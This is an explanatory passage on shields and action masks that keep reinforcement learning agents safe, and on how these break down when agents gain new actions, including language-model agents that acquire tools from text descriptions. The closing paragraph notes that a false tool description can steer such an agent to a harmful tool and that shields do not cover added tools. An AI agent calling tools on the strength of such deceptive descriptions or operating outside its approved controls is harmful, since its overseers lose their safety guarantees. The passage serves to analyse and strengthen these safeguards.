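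An action mask hides permitted actions in states where they would be unsafe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how to produce such masks for small grid worlds in which an agent has to avoid lava or a pursuer. A program automatically converts the grid world into a formal model, and a single computation before training determines the risk of each action. Repeating the conversion after a change in the action set would therefore take little work, but a physical robot has no program that could generate its model.

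Masks are one form of shield, Alshiekh and colleagues' term for a component that stops a learning agent from taking unsafe actions. An engineer writes the safety rules in a formal language for describing sequences of events and supplies a coarse model of the environment. An algorithm then works out which actions could lead to a violation that the controller can no longer prevent. For the tank, the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres and forces it open when the level is too low. A shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions before each choice or check the choice afterwards and replace it if it is unsafe. The second arrangement works with an agent that has finished training and has no information about the shield, so in principle an engineer could add it to any of the systems for unseen actions.

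The guarantee holds only in environments that match the model, so Alshiekh and colleagues count every situation that contradicts the model as a win for the controller. If the tank's inflow reached three litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could raise the level to 102, and the shield would allow it.

The shield's model and rules cover only the actions it was built with, so the simplest response to a new action is to block it. This preserves the guarantee if connecting the new device has not changed what the old actions do, but the agent can never use the new action.

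Hamel-De le Court and colleagues developed a shield that does not need an exact model, but it does need samples of what each action does, including any new one. From these samples it estimates a range of possible probabilities for each outcome, wide enough to contain the true probability with high confidence, and it always uses the worst value in that range. It then gives the agent a budget of risk. If the budget is 5 per cent and an action's worst-case probability of disaster is 20 per cent, the agent may choose that action with a probability of at most 25 per cent when its alternative is safe, because 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. In their experiments the learned shields kept agents safe, and the agents' returns improved as the number of samples grew. Shields that relied on single estimates of the probabilities sometimes violated the limit.

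This shield also requires its model to have the same actions as the environment, so an engineer would have to add a new control to the model and collect samples of it. Without samples, the worst case is certain disaster, and the agent could press the control at most once, and only with a probability of 5 per cent. The engineer would need about 300 trials without a failure to establish with 95 per cent confidence that the control fails less than 1 per cent of the time in one state. The agent could then use it five times in that state within its budget. The shield prevents the agent from making harmful trials on its own, but someone still has to test the control, preferably in a simulator or under supervision.

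A simpler filter is to refuse actions that are too far from those in training. For the 2020 method, a program could reject any new tool whose representation is more than some threshold distance from the nearest training tool's. Success declined gradually with distance, which supports such a check, but none of the seven systems includes one. It would not work for Headless-AD, because random codes carry no information about similarity. A small distance also does not guarantee safety, since two cannons that differ by a few degrees have similar representations even if one points at a person. Measuring the difference in effects would help more, because under the smoothness assumption of Chandak and colleagues, that difference limits how much more dangerous the new action can be. The filter would also reject the most unfamiliar tools, which may be the ones the agent was missing.

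Language-model agents, programs in which a language model chooses and calls software tools, can gain a new action from a paragraph of text. A developer writes down a tool's name, purpose and expected inputs, and the model calls the tool by writing its name and inputs. This requires no change to the model's weights, which already include output weights for every word. An agent's incompetence with a new tool therefore offers little protection when the description is clear, and a false description can direct the model to a harmful tool before the model has tried anything. Shields do not automatically prevent this. The one that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues published in 2026 applies only when its actions match those of the environment, and adding a single tool breaks that match. A developer can still restrict such an agent with a separate program that refuses calls to unapproved tools. That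 program should check the code each tool runs, because someone could change the code without changing the description.
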